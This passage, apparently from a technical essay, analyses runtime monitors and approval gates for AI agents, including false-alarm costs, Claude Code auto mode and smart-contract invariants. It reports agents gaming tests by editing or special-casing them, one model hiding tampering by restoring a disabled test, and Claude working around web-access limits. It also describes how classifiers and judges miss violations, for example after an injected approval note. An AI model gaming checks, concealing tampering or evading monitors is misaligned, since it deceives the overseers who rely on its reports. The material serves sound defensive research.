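Five AI agents who saw each task's purpose but not its gate wrote another 38 mutants, which were subtler. In some, a contract kept the required heading, but the text under it negated the obligation. In others, the agent deleted the faulty item instead of repairing it.

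The mutants exposed 47 defects in gates that had passed review and shipped. The paper sometimes calls these 47 gates, but the figure counts regression tests, and one gate may account for several:

- 20 cases in which a gate accepted a damaged file
- 14 in which it still did so after a partial repair
- 11 in which it reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the file
- 2 in which it rejected a good file

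So 34 of the 47 were misses. The paper describes all 47 as vacuity, which does not fit the two wrongly rejected files.

The measurement itself had gaps at first. An early version silently skipped 24 tasks because it could run only one kind of gate. After the researchers fixed that, 84 of the 233 mechanical mutants were reported as "could not run" and dropped from the count. The remaining results looked perfect because the hard cases were missing.

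After repairing the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the mutants again. The gates rejected all 209 damaged files, 171 of them produced mechanically and 38 written by agents. The researchers had repaired the gates until they rejected these same mutants, so the result showed only that this set could reveal no more faults, which they call saturation. It does not establish that the miss rate is below 1.8%, the 95% confidence bound calculated from zero misses in 209 files. All three mechanical methods also destroyed the whole file, so they repeatedly tested whether a gate would detect a total loss of content.

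The researchers then froze the gates and tried a new family of mutants that kept a file's structure but removed its content. Documents kept their headings but lost the text beneath them, data files kept their required fields but lost the values, and programs kept their functions but lost the code inside them. The frozen gates accepted 21 of the 67 mutants, but seven of those 21 were wrongly labelled. For example, one task requires that no test contain a fixed delay, and emptying the tests meets that requirement. Without those seven, the gates had accepted 14 of 60 damaged files, or 23.3% (95% confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

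Three of the 14 misses came from the gates for privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing agreements. The researchers had earlier fixed a gate for operating manuals that accepted headings with no text, but they had not fixed a similar flaw in these three. A data-processing agreement consisting only of its clause headings still passed.

The 23.3% is also not a general miss rate, because it depends on the kind of damage in the new mutants. It is unknown how often these gates would miss an agent's natural errors. The practical lesson for an editing monitor is to keep some test edits out of the repair process and to add new kinds of damage rather than more of the old kind. These should include altered digits and reversed claims, since the stronger models in Laban and colleagues' tests mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it.

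However, held-out mutants cannot expose a self-attested check, because they alter the agent's files and the fault lies in the code around the gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues found their three cases only when two AI agents audited that code.

A limit can also appear in the settings but have no effect. All 69 tasks declared a time limit, but the engine checked it only between attempts, so one task with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt. To find limits that may not work, the researchers suggest asking whether any test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces them.

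### Retries multiply the chance of a miss

A monitor that lets the agent try again gives it another chance to slip through. Suppose that every attempt is a bad edit, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing. The monitor rejects all ten attempts with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If a monitor misses 5% of bad edits, an agent that makes three independent attempts has a 14% chance of getting at least one past it. To keep that chance at 5% over ten attempts, the monitor could miss only about 0.5% of bad edits. Ten attempts is realistic, since at least 65 of Bhardwaj and colleagues' 69 tasks allowed that many.

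The calculation assumes that the agent never gets the edit right. If half its attempts are good and the check accepts all of them, only about 5% of accepted edits are bad, because the agent usually produces a good edit before a bad one passes. Retries are therefore most dangerous when the agent cannot do what the user asked.

In practice, an agent's attempts to pass a check are not independent. A fixed check gives the same result for the same edit, so resubmitting a rejected edit does not help, and a check that accepts empty clauses will accept them every time. Feedback can also raise the chance of passing on the next attempt, because the agent learns from a rejection which condition it broke.

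A developer can limit the risk by allowing fewer attempts and then passing the problem to the user. Bhardwaj and colleagues' engine also stops when the agent makes no progress. In one experiment it stopped after three attempts that changed nothing, although the task allowed ten.

### Adding a model judge

Where no fixed check can decide whether an edit is good, a developer may want a model's opinion as well. Let α be a monitor's miss rate and β its false-alarm rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if an edit must pass both a fixed check F and a judge J, then

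α(F and J) ≤ α(F) and β(F and J) ≥ β(F)

Any bad edit that passes both F and the judge has passed F, so adding the judge can reduce the number of bad edits that get through but cannot increase it. Any good edit that F rejects stays rejected, and the judge may reject more. This holds however poor the judge is. If passing either one were enough, both effects would reverse, so the engine does not allow that combination.

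The theorem also means that misleading text can, at worst, leave the document with only the protection of the fixed check. A sentence in a document might persuade the judge to approve a bad edit, but it doesn't affect a program that counts headings. The fixed check gives no protection against edit E, because reversing a claim passes every fixed check on structure, size and sources described above. A fixed check can also give the wrong result if it treats outside text as a trusted record, as happened with the planted account lines in Kekatos and colleagues' tests.

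Another problem arises when the agent can retry, because the theorem compares verdicts on a fixed set of edits. Suppose 80% of attempts are good, and the fixed check passes all of those and 5% of the bad ones. About 1.2% of accepted edits are then bad. Now add a judge that rejects half of the good edits and none of the bad ones. If the agent retries until an edit passes, the share of bad edits among those accepted doubles to about 2.4%. A judge can cause this increase only if it performs worse than random, but misleading text could make it do so. The developer should therefore measure the judge's performance over whole runs as well as on single edits.

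### Do agents aim at the check?

An agent can exploit the defects described so far without effort. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether agents work towards passing a check even when that means ignoring the task. The researchers took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. One version had a single test that expected the wrong answer, and the other had two tests that contradicted each other. They instructed the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Passing therefore meant ignoring the instructions, so they counted every pass as cheating.

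OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of repair tasks on real software projects when one test was wrong, and in 54% when the tasks had contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong test, it cheated in only 2.9%. When Claude models cheated, they mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including special-casing, which means writing code that checks for a test's input and returns the answer that passes the test.

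In November 2026, Ghosh reported results for three Claude 5.5 models on the short problems. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). None of the models passed a task with contradictory tests. Ghosh did not test the larger projects on which GPT-5 had high cheating rates, so these figures do not show that newer models have largely stopped cheating.

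All 55 cheats in Ghosh's main study ended as special cases in the code. The models did not seem to be trying to hide them. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case in all 55. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats. So an agent's silence is poor evidence that its edit was honest, and asking for a report is an easy extra safeguard.

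One added sentence in the prompt greatly reduced cheating by Sonnet on the same 60 tasks.

| Added sentence | Tasks in which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Sonnet's results on the unaltered tasks barely changed, at 28 or 29 passes out of 30. In a later experiment, Ghosh also gave the model a second command tool and falsely described it as unrecorded, but Sonnet did not shift its cheating to that tool. The bare instruction worked best, so fear of detection may not explain the effect. The effect might also be smaller in other models. In *ImpossibleBench*, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating on short problems from over 85% to 1%, but on the software projects only from 66% to 54%.

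Detecting this behaviour may take more than a fixed rule. *EPISTEME* (2026) separates tampering with the test file from tailoring the code to a faulty test, and treats both as checkable by a program without a judge. Such checks are easier on a benchmark, where the researchers know which test is faulty. Ghosh's fixed rules caught 27 of the 55 cheats. One rule searched the code for values copied from the tests, so it missed special cases that a model had written as general rules. A model judge caught all 55 but also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. On *ImpossibleBench*'s larger projects, model judges caught only 42% to 65% of cheats.

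Comparing the files before and after a run can also miss tampering. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet disabled a failing test, ran the tests and put the original back. The final test file was identical to the first, and only the record of each action showed the change.

Agents also get around restrictions outside such benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, Claude reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of runs reviewed, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal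 tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, so readers cannot tell from it how common these actions are.

Those restrictions limited access and did not check content, but a blocking monitor faces a similar risk. If it rejects an edit made with the editing tool, the agent may make the same change with a shell command.

### Whether to show the agent the check

These results support the view that a visible check becomes a target. The danger is greatest when the check only roughly measures what the user wants. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue, one gate tests whether "the prose is readable" by requiring an average of at most 25 words per sentence, which an agent could achieve by splitting sentences at random. Likewise, an agent that knows a report must keep 80% of its words can delete a section and add filler to reach that threshold.

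However, an agent cannot repair an honest mistake unless it is told what went wrong. The diagnosis of Cassette-Editor's one rejected patch allowed the agent to correct the placement of the music. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two of their engine's seven programs for assembling prompts left out the list of files that the agent must not change, so some agents lost an attempt for breaking a rule they had never received.

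Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary software tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the rate of cheating on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Which effect matters more depends on how often tasks are impossible. If 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible, these rates imply about 28 more completed tasks and two or three more cheats. Feedback is then worth having unless the harm from one cheat is more than about eleven times the benefit of one completed task. A cheat could be that harmful because it looks like a success and may go unnoticed.

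Withholding feedback would also leave much of the cheating in place. In 16 of Ghosh's 55 cases, the model wrote the special case before running any tests. The number of earlier test failures did not distinguish cheats from other runs either, so seeing the faulty test seems to have been enough to prompt the cheating.

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero in *ImpossibleBench*, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Giving them read-only access restored their performance and prevented tampering, but they could still special-case the tests. When agents could stop and ask for human help after finding an error in the task, cheating on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

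Some document checks can safely be visible to the agent because it can pass them only by doing what the user wants. For example, an agent that aims to keep all text outside section 6 identical will leave that text alone. The monitor can also safely report that section 7 is missing, provided it compares the restored section with the baseline word for word. Word counts and lists of permitted numbers are easier to satisfy without preserving the content, so a developer should back them up with a check hidden from the agent. If the hidden check fails, the monitor should refer the edit to the user, because repeated rejections would gradually reveal what the check tests.

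## What false alarms cost

A monitor takes some of the user's time whenever it refers an edit to them or blocks a harmless one. Even an accurate monitor can waste a lot of time, because most of its alarms will be false if destructive edits are rare.

### Most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 edits, of which 100 are destructive. A monitor catches 90% of the destructive edits and flags 5% of the legitimate ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct. If it flagged only 0.5% of the legitimate edits, it would raise about 140 alarms, and about 65% of them would be correct.

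In general, if a share π of all edits is destructive, and the monitor has miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

The table gives this share for a monitor that catches 90% of destructive edits.

| Destructive edits | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 65% |
| 1 in 20 | 49% | 90% |

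Catching more destructive edits barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. If the monitor in the first example caught all 100 destructive edits, 17% of its alarms would be correct instead of 15%. A better agent lowers that share, because it makes fewer destructive edits while the monitor still flags the same percentage of good ones. If one run in a hundred contained an attack, about 98% of the alarms from Kekatos and colleagues' approval rules, which flagged 29.3% of benign runs, would be false.

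### When blocking is worth it

A monitor that is usually wrong can still be worth having if the damage it prevents is large enough. Let p be the probability that an edit is destructive, given everything the monitor has observed. Let C be the cost of blocking a good edit and L the loss from letting a destructive one through. Blocking then costs (1 − p)C on average, and allowing the edit costs pL. Blocking is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

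p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a wrongly blocked edit wastes 2 minutes of the user's time and a destructive edit takes 120 minutes to repair. Blocking an edit then saves time on average if the chance that it is destructive is above 2/122, or 1.6%. The monitor should therefore block an edit when its alarm has a 15% chance of being right, even though about five in six of those blocks will be mistakes. Over the 10,000 edits, blocking saves 10,800 minutes of repair and wastes 990 minutes on false alarms.

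Blocking is less useful when rollback is quick. If the user can find and restore the old version in 6 minutes, L falls to 6 and the threshold rises to 25%. Blocking on the same alarms now saves only 540 minutes, while the false alarms still take up 990, so the user would be better off without blocking. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, false alarms take up 99 minutes and blocking saves time overall.

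However, rollback lowers L only if someone notices the damage while the old version still exists. If the user notices nine out of ten destructive edits in time, the average loss is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 120 = 17.4 minutes, and the threshold is about 10%. Backups therefore reduce the expected loss from corruption less than from deletion, because corruption is easier to overlook.

Real losses are often hard to reverse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks with known outcomes, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were at least partly unrecoverable, though this last category includes leaked passwords and keys as well as lost files. People seldom publicly report losses they reversed quickly, so the true share of permanent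 losses is probably lower.

### The trade-off depends on the evidence

A developer can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. The number of extra false alarms per avoided miss depends on the evidence the monitor receives. Suppose it receives only the amount by which each edit shortens the text, and the 10,000 edits divide as follows.

| Change in length | Destructive edits | Legitimate edits | Chance that the edit is destructive |
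|---|---|---|---|
| Large drop | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| Moderate drop | 30 | 891 | 3.3% |
| Little or no drop | 10 | 8,910 | 0.1% |

If the monitor blocks only the large drops, it misses 40% of destructive edits and stops 1% of legitimate ones. If it also blocks the moderate drops, it misses 10% of destructive edits and stops 10% of legitimate ones. Under the cost rule, the monitor should block both groups at a threshold of 1.6% and only the large drops at 25%. It can also block all the large drops and a random half of the moderate ones, which misses 25% of destructive edits and stops 5.5% of legitimate ones.

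Ray proves that no rule using the same evidence can beat this frontier (Theorem 2). For any given miss rate, a rule gets the lowest false-alarm rate by first blocking the edits whose evidence is most common among destructive edits relative to legitimate ones. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Combining several programs does not help if they all use the same evidence. Additional evidence can help, and it never makes the best rule worse.

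An experiment with coding agents shows how much additional evidence can matter. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary build files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project, so it can also delete the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated container, records the resulting changes, and gives a short report to a model that approves or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the container and sends the agent the reason.

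The test used 102 tasks in which a routine command triggers hidden damage. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

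Predicting a command's effects reduced the harm but not the false alarms, because the model's predictions remained uncertain. Observing the effects nearly eliminated the false alarms but added about half a second to each allowed command. The benchmark deliberately uses commands whose text reveals almost nothing about their effects, so the difference is larger than it would be for most commands. Staging likewise lets a document monitor observe an edit's effects instead of predicting them.

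### Choosing a threshold from few examples

A model judge typically returns a score, and the developer has to decide how high a score should block an action. Ray uses conformal calibration to set this threshold. The developer chooses a target miss rate δ, collects n known violations, and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. The monitor then blocks any action that scores at least as high as the score at position (n + 1)δ, rounded down. If future violations resemble the collected ones, the expected miss rate is at most δ.

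With too few example violations, the method blocks everything. For a target miss rate of 5% and 18 examples, (n + 1)δ is 0.95, which rounds down to zero, so no score is low enough to count as safe. This happened to all 23 judges that Ray tested, because of the sample size rather than the judges' quality: the data contained only 35 violations, and each calibration used half of them. At a target of 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. At 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm that it had met the target.

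A target of missing at most 5% of destructive edits requires at least 19 examples of such edits. If the target is instead a 5% chance of any miss in a session of 20 edits, the simplest calculation divides it equally among the edits, which allows 0.25% for each and requires at least 399 examples. If one edit in a hundred is destructive, collecting that many real examples would take about 40,000 edits. Ray shows that a developer can avoid dividing the target by calibrating on whole sessions, but those sessions must be representative of later ones.

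The guarantee also fails if later violations look different from the examples. Ray added a 16-token note about an administrator's prior approval to the text that 11 judges received, without changing the requests. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the judges. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and two of those, both Claude models, missed fewer violations with the note.

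### Blocking changes what the agent does next

These calculations treat each edit as a separate decision, but an agent responds to being blocked. To measure the overall effect, Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a monitor, then again with each of two judges. The judges were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

| Monitor | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
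|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7B judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3B judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The 3B judge prevented 41 attacks but caused about 70 tasks to fail, so it is worth using if a successful attack is at least 1.7 times as bad as a failed task. About 57 of those failures were in office-work tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a monitor. All 41 prevented attacks were in the other three areas, where the judge caused about 13 tasks to fail. A developer could keep most of the benefit by running this monitor only in areas where attacks succeed without it. The 7B judge's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant across the areas.

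Some attacks succeeded only when a monitor was present. In a second run of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B judge and 5 succeeded only with it. For the 7B judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the added successes to blocked calls that led the agent to act differently. Chance may account for some of them, since the number of successful attacks without a monitor fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs.

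A similar problem can arise with edits, for example when PatchWrite rejects a narrow edit and then rewrites the whole section, which puts more text at risk.

Because of these reactions, records of an agent working without a monitor are not enough to determine what a monitor would be worth. Ray proves this with two imaginary agents that each propose up to two actions. Both propose a harmful first action equally often, and if it goes ahead, both follow it with a harmless one, so their records without a monitor are the same. If a monitor blocks the first action, agent A then proposes a harmless one, but agent B sometimes proposes another harmful one.

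Suppose the first action is harmful 10% of the time, agent B's second attempt is harmful half the time, and the judge gives every action the same score. To prevent all harm, the monitor must block every first action from both agents and every second action from B. This blocks an average of 0.9 harmless actions per run for A and 1.4 for B. Analyzing the earlier records could not have revealed this difference, so the developer has to run the agent with the monitor switched on to find it.

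Ray's more general rule for blocking includes the agent's reaction. If Γ is the extra cost expected later because of the block, the threshold becomes

p ≥ (C + Γ) / (C + L)

If a false alarm wastes 2 minutes and a destructive edit that gets through wastes 120, the monitor should block any edit with more than a 1.6% chance of being destructive. If the agent is also expected to spend 10 minutes on fruitless retries after a block, that threshold rises to about 10%. If the agent instead usually responds to a block with a better edit, its response saves time, and the monitor should block more readily.

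Keeping a record of what it has blocked also helps a monitor avoid false alarms. In a two-step example that Ray worked out exactly, a retry was much more likely to be harmful if the first attempt had looked suspicious. With the risk held to 5%, a monitor that kept a record of the first attempt blocked an average of 0.55 good actions per run, compared with 1.14 for one that applied the same score threshold throughout.

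### Users approve almost everything

A monitor can prompt the user instead of acting automatically, but then its value depends on how carefully the user answers. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they do not approve everything out of habit.

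A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.

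If users rejected destructive edits at the same rate, a monitor that caught 90% of them and asked about each one would stop only about 12%. Users might pay more attention to a monitor that rarely interrupts them, but the study did not test this.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 cases that Zhong and colleagues collected. In one of them, a Cursor user disabled the editor's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A false alarm may therefore lead the user to switch off the monitor and lose its protection against later edits.

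In 31 of the 290 cases, including some of those with automatic approval, the prompts gave the user too little information. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains. A more useful prompt would show what the command will change.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic built auto mode to replace most of these prompts with a model's decision. It has been the default starting mode on every plan since Claude Code version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

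Actions that only read files go ahead without a check, and so do edits to files inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of the tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

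The classifier first quickly decides whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it examines the action again with more careful reasoning. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Legitimate actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
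|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

If one action in a hundred were dangerous, about 10% of blocks would be correct with the quick decision alone, and about 68% with both steps. Nine misses in a sample of only 52 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

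A false-alarm rate of just 0.4% gives a 55% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 checked actions. Anthropic limits the disruption by returning the reason for the block to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Cursor uses the same approach in its Auto-review mode. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but Cursor reports that the mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of conversations.

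Auto mode performed much worse on ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in projects where other people's jobs had similar names. Of the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so these rates are compatible with Anthropic's figures for everyday work, but they show how much a monitor's error rates can vary with the kind of request. Across all actions, the false-alarm rate was 9.2% when the request concerned low-risk resources and 34.8% when it concerned high-risk ones.

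Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions, counting those that the classifier never checked. More than a third of all changes were edits to project files. For instance, when the command for deleting stored files was unavailable, the agent edited the list of files directly. Anthropic exempts such edits because users can review them through version control. The exemption fits the cost rule, since an edit that is easy to reverse has a low L. But edits B to E would never reach the classifier if the agent made them with the editing tool, so auto mode can complement a monitor for document edits but cannot replace one.

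Anthropic's later tests were more favourable. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

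### Logging, warning, undoing and asking

The least disruptive way for a monitor to respond to a suspicious edit is to log an alarm without blocking the edit. A false alarm then causes no trouble until someone reads the log, but a destructive edit also stays in place until then. Developers can use logging to test a new check, counting how many of its alarms are correct before they let it block anything. They still can't learn from the log how the agent would respond to a block.

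A monitor can also warn the agent and let it undo its own change. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, shows the agent a summary of what each command changed and keeps every change provisional until the user accepts it. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, Claude noticed the problem and restored the earlier state in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. After a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, Claude noted the deletion and treated it as normal. Warning the agent therefore works best when the damage is plainly unrelated to the task. The user could still reject the changes in all three cases.

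Wu and colleagues compared this approach with blocking on their 102 dangerous tasks. With YoloFS, the agent undid its changes in 66 runs but completed 22.5% of the tasks safely. With Caper, which blocks the harmful command and explains why, the agent safely completed 60.8%. Part of the difference comes from the surrounding software, because YoloFS ran inside Claude Code and Caper did not. When Caper also ran inside Claude Code, the agent safely completed 40.2%. The explanation probably helps because the agent learns from it which effect to avoid. When Caper blocked a database migration that would also have deleted three tables, the agent made a backup and ran only the migration script.

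Asking the user works well only if the user pays attention. Suppose an alarm has a 15% chance of being right, answering a prompt takes one minute, and, as before, blocking a good edit loses 2 minutes and allowing a destructive one loses 120. The average loss is 18 minutes if the edit is allowed, 1.7 if it is blocked, and 1 if the monitor asks a user who always answers correctly. If the user approves every good edit but rejects only 13.6% of bad ones, asking loses 16.6 minutes on average, almost as much as having no monitor. With these figures, asking such a user is never the best choice, however likely the edit is to be destructive.

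A monitor can make users more likely to answer carefully by prompting them less often and about things they can judge. YoloFS requests permission to use a particular file or folder, and the user's answer then applies to every command that touches it. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed about the same share of the tasks either way.

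## What earlier deployments of runtime checks found

Most measurements of how well monitors work on agents come from benchmarks, whose tasks are narrower than real work. Runtime checks have been used for longer on ordinary programs, payments, encyclopedia articles and stored files. Results from those uses are a better guide to what causes false alarms and what happens once people learn what a rule forbids.

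### Published rules for Java programs

The documentation for the standard library of the programming language Java explains how programs should call each routine. Researchers turned sentences with words like "must" and "should" from four widely used parts of this documentation into 182 formal rules. Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues tested whether these rules find bugs in *How Good Are the Specs?* (2016). They attached a monitor called JavaMOP to 200 open-source projects, ran the projects' tests along with some automatically generated ones, and inspected 652 places where the code broke a rule. When a violation looked like a bug, they usually sent the project's developers a fix.

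The rules found bugs, and by the time of publication developers had accepted 74 of the 95 fixes the researchers submitted and rejected three. But 82.81% of the violations that the researchers could classify were false alarms. The study doesn't report what share of correct code set off an alarm.

The least useful rule was the best known, and papers on runtime verification have long used it as their standard example. It requires a program to call hasNext before taking the next item from an iterator, which steps through the items in a collection. The rule produced 150 false alarms and uncovered four real bugs. It accepts no check other than hasNext, so it flags a program that takes the first item after checking that the list isn't empty, even though this is safe.

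Other rules were too broad. One forbade any change to a table of keys and values while a program steps through it. Adding a key then causes an error, but replacing the value under an existing key is safe, and all nine violations the researchers inspected were harmless. Two rules about closing output streams caused about a fifth of all false alarms by flagging calls that had no effect.

Some of the rules for agents described above have the same weakness. Soteria requires an agent to list a directory before deleting a file, even if the agent has just created the file and doesn't need the listing to confirm that it exists.

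Only 11 of the 182 rules led to a bug, and 119 were never broken. If the researchers had kept ten of those 11 and dropped the rest, including the iterator rule, they would still have had 106 of the 110 true violations, with 100 false alarms instead of 530. The share of alarms that were false would have fallen from 83% to 49%. This selection relies on hindsight, so it would probably do less well on new projects. Still, a trial period in which an editing monitor only logs violations would expose its worst rules in the same way. Legunsen and colleagues observed that rules with very many violations were almost always ineffective.

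Running the monitor took little time compared with inspecting the violations it reported. Checking all 182 rules together made the tests take up to 4.3 times as long on average, but that added only about 12 seconds per project. The researchers inspected 852 violations, including 200 from a second set of rules. Inspecting them and preparing the fixes took an estimated 1,200 hours, or about 1.4 hours per violation. Few users could spend that long on each alarm when an agent can make hundreds of edits in a day.

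An agent would also read the alarm and try to satisfy the rule, whether or not the rule was right. Even the human developers sometimes did this. One accepted a fix with the comment, "While I'm not convinced it is necessary, this will cause no harm." An unnecessary fix to a document can do harm, for example if an agent restores a heading the user wanted to remove. The developers who rejected fixes knew something about their programs that the researchers did not. An agent may know less about the document than its user, so the error message should give it the option of asking the user.

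### Rules learned from past runs

Writing rules by hand takes skill and time, so researchers have built tools that infer them from recordings of running programs. Legunsen and colleagues obtained 223 rules that another group had inferred from sequences of calls. They discarded 206 after a brief inspection, often because a rule imposed an order on unrelated calls. For the other 17, 97.89% of the violations they classified were false alarms, a higher rate than for the hand-written rules. Such tools can turn a common pattern into a rule even when programs don't have to follow it. One of the 17 rules, for example, forbade calling hasNext twice in a row, which is harmless.

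Smart contracts offer a larger test of learned rules. They are programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that hold money and move it when someone sends them a transaction. The ledger keeps every past transaction, so researchers can learn rules from the complete history. A failed check in the contract undoes the whole transaction, much as staging discards an edit to a file.

In *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 27 thefts from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. In one of them, in October 2020, an attacker took about $33.8 million from Harvest Finance, an investment service. The attacker borrowed a large sum, used it to distort a market price that Harvest relied on, then made a deposit and withdrew it at a profit. The attacker did all this three times in a single transaction. It was the first transaction in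 which another program, instead of a person's account, called the contract's withdrawal routine, and it used more computation than any earlier transaction with the contract.

The researchers collected 23 templates for rules that would catch such oddities. One template limits how much anyone may withdraw at once but leaves the amount blank. Their tool, Trace2Inv, fills in the blanks from the first 70% of a contract's transactions. They tested the resulting rules on the remaining 30% and on the thefts. Then, for each rule, they worked out by hand whether an attacker who knew it could have got around it.

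| What the rule requires | Thefts blocked, of 27 | Still fully blocked if the attacker adapts | Legitimate transactions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing allowance at the start is below a limit | 18 | 0 | 2.4% |
| Values that affect a transfer are below a limit | 18 | 12 | 1.6% |
| Amount withdrawn is below a limit | 17 | 12 | 0.4% |
| The caller is a person's account | 15 | 15 | 0.2% |
| No deposit and withdrawal in the same block | 11 | 10 | 0% |
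| Price is within its past range | 5 | 3 | 22.3% |

(A block is a batch of transactions that the ledger records together.)

The rule on prices blocked so much legitimate business because prices changed and the range it had learned from old transactions went out of date. Rules on the total amount lent or issued had the same problem, with false-alarm rates of 12.6% and 7.9%. A fixed baseline for a document goes out of date in the same way. Limits on single withdrawals stayed useful longer because people's habits changed less than prices did.

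Combining rules helped, but no combination both stopped the most thefts and blocked the fewest legitimate transactions. One combination blocked any transaction that broke at least one of three rules. It stopped 23 thefts but also blocked 3.99% of legitimate transactions. Another required a person's account and compliance with at least one of two other rules. It stopped 20 thefts and blocked only 0.28% of legitimate transactions. The paper's abstract gives the 23 thefts and the 0.28% in the same sentence, but they come from different combinations.

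These checks cost little to run. On four contracts, the combined rules would raise transaction fees by an estimated 0.68% at most if the contracts used a cheaper form of temporary storage that Ethereum introduced in 2024. Without it, the increase was as high as 4.09%.

### Why many learned rules do worse than a few

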